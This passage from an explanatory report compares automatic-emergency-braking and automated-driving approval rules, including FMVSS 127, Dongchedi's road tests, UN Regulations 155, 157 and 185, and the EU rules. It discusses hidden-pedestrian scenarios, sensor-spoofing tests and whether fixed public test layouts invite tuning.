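| Pass rule | Points that fall with impact speed | No contact |
| Repetition | Two extra runs after a failed check | None to make up for a contact |
| False braking | Dossier, with optional checks | Two fixed tests with a 0.25 g limit |

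The automatic emergency braking requirements do not bind cars on sale in 2026. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives 1 September 2029 as the compliance date, with a further year for small manufacturers. In the same notice, NHTSA corrected an error in the obstructed-pedestrian scenario and, apart from making a few clarifications, rejected the petitioners' requests. A January 2025 NHTSA notice with the same title delayed the effective date of those amendments.

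### Dongchedi's tests on Chinese roads

Independent testers can stage scenes that neither programme includes. In July 2025 the Chinese car platform Dongchedi, working with the state broadcaster CCTV, published driver-assistance tests of 36 cars on real roads. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) describes tests with dummies, mock vehicles and conditions resembling real traffic.

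| | Scenarios | Cars | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 6 | 36 | 183 | 44 (24%) |
| City | 9 | 26 | 233 | 103 (44%) |

The "216 crashes" in the headline of Electrek's *A Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) can't be right if there were only 183 highway runs and 44 passed. The number is 36 cars times six scenarios.

Dongchedi's ranking of the cars is less well supported than the low overall pass rate, because 183 runs for 216 combinations can't have included many repeats. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) reports that two Tesla models ranked highest with five passes each, and that several Chinese brands had models with three. If the six scenarios were a random sample of similar highway situations, five passes out of six would be consistent with a true pass rate between 44% and 97%, and three out of six with one between 19% and 81% (95% Wilson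 intervals).

Critics also attacked the method. iChongqing reports complaints that Dongchedi controlled the variables poorly and allegations that people interfered with some runs or blocked sensors, but doesn't attribute either to a named manufacturer. Dongchedi replied that the results apply only to the specific scenarios. Tesla's Elon Musk celebrated the company's "top results", while its vice-president Grace Tao said that rankings weren't the focus.

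If the complaints are true, they mainly affect the comparison between brands, because a different gap or a blocked sensor could make a car fail a test it would otherwise pass. Dongchedi would have to publish the speed, distance and exposure time for each run to settle the matter. The results also don't apply to robotaxis, since every car had a driver who was supposed to supervise it.

### Approving an automated driving system

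In Europe and Japan, an approval authority checks a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads where pedestrians are not allowed, so it has no test in which a child steps out from behind a parked van. But it requires the system to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h.

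The regulation has two kinds of sudden obstacle that suit a motorway better. In one, the car in front swerves and exposes a stationary vehicle, motorcycle or person. In the other, a slower car cuts in. The system must avoid the car that cuts in if the time to collision at that moment exceeds

relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

This is the reaction-window condition from the first section, with a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². If the other car is 50 km/h slower, the threshold is 1.51 seconds. The duty applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At ten frames a second, that is about seven frames, which is enough for a tracker that needs three detections but not for one that waits a full second.

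Beyond these cases, the system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation uses a model of a competent and careful driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. Manufacturers may use simulation where track tests are difficult if they show how well its results match those of physical tests.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles and robotaxis. The test scenarios depend on the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate. A robotaxi for streets lined with parked cars would need test cases with hidden pedestrians, while a lorry on a fenced route between two depots might not. The manufacturer has to show that its simulation is credible in terms of capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose.

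The EU rules compare overall risk with that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services, and set an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/p rule for runs without a failure, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years to drive that many hours. Manufacturers cannot do that before approval, so they have to rely on simulation, track tests and reasoning about how the system works.

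### The new UN regulation is not yet in force

The new UN regulation on automated driving systems is meant for a much wider range of vehicles and roads than Regulation 157. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, approved it, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June 2026.

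That vote did not make it law. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the governments concerned of draft Regulation No. 185. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and it will enter into force on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A country that has objected, or has said that it won't yet apply the regulation, will not be bound from that date.

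WP.29 also approved a parallel global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that this regulation takes effect only through each member's own rulemaking.

Both texts rely on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel text requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and a plan to monitor vehicles after they go on sale. The benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* notes that the testing methods, including simulation, must be credible.

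Under this approach, a manufacturer can't address the hidden child just by tuning the car to one dummy at 5 km/h, because the safety case has to cover the streets where the vehicle will drive. But two manufacturers may choose different gaps, child speeds and reference drivers, and outsiders may then be unable to compare the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a draft guidance document gives examples but adds no obligations, so its examples would not be required tests.

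In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology. That seems right, especially since no authority has yet had to judge a safety case under them.

### What Regulation 155 requires for spoofed sensors

UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, covers the cybersecurity of cars with and without an ADS. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks. For each vehicle type, it has to assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test whether the protection works. The approval authority then checks a sample of the measures on a vehicle, focusing on high risks.

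An annex lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, including interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, false messages such as fake satellite positioning signals, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example of manipulation is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. A false car in LiDAR data reasonably fits the description of sensor interference, but the annex does not specify a number of points, distance, duration or maximum braking for it.

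Suppose two manufacturers test their cars against the false lead vehicle from the earlier specification. One injects 200 points at walking pace and accepts any result short of a full emergency stop. The other injects 1,000 points at 60 km/h and fails the car if it brakes 3 m/s² harder than in the run without the false vehicle. Both could present a risk assessment, a protective measure and a test report. An authority might reject the first test as insufficient, but it would have to rely on its own judgement, because the regulation sets no figure that the test fails to meet.

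| Rules | Applies to | Status in October 2026 | Hidden pedestrian | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Driver assistance | In use, voluntary | Fixed layout, scored in points | No test |
| FMVSS 127 | Driver assistance | Compliance by September 2029 | Fixed layout, no contact | No attack, but two false-braking tests |
| UN Regulation 157 | ADS on motorways | In force | None, but a vehicle ahead can hide an obstacle | No standard test |
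| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | In force | Depends on the ODD | No standard test |
| UN draft Regulation 185 | ADS in general | Not before late January 2027 | Part of the safety case | No standard test |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity of both | In force | Not covered | Risk assessment and evidence of testing |

None of the six prescribes a standard sensor-spoofing test with a pass mark.

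### Should the tests be fixed and public?

The best argument for a fixed test is that other people can repeat it. When Euro NCAP reports that a car hit the child dummy at 24 km/h, a second laboratory can set up the same two parked cars and repeat the test. Nobody can repeat the closed-road trial by Liu and colleagues, because they didn't disclose the vehicle or its speed. The dispute over Dongchedi's method would also have been shorter if its runs had followed a published layout.

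The drawback is that engineers can tune a system to a layout they know. Gerstenecker and colleagues found a similar effect in simulation when they changed familiar scenes, but they tested research models, not production emergency brakes.

Euro NCAP's random draws only partly reduce this problem. The manufacturer doesn't know which combinations the laboratory will pick, but it knows all the speeds, the dummy and the three alternative layouts. A laboratory could check for tuning by adding a few unpublished runs close to the published ones, for instance at 47 km/h with a gap of 1.3 m and a dummy in a different coat. One poor result might only reflect a threshold in the software, but poor results in most of the added runs, after good ones in the published runs, would be hard to explain without tuning.

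Attackers can also read a spoofing standard. If it specified a ghost that lasts half a second, they would try one that lasts 0.7 seconds. The right values also differ between sensors, as the measurements on nine LiDARs showed. A regulator could publish the sensor effect, the measured limits and the maximum permitted braking, and let the laboratory choose the ghost's position and duration within those limits on the day of the test. The laboratory would also have to pair each ghost with a real child, as in the four-cell test.
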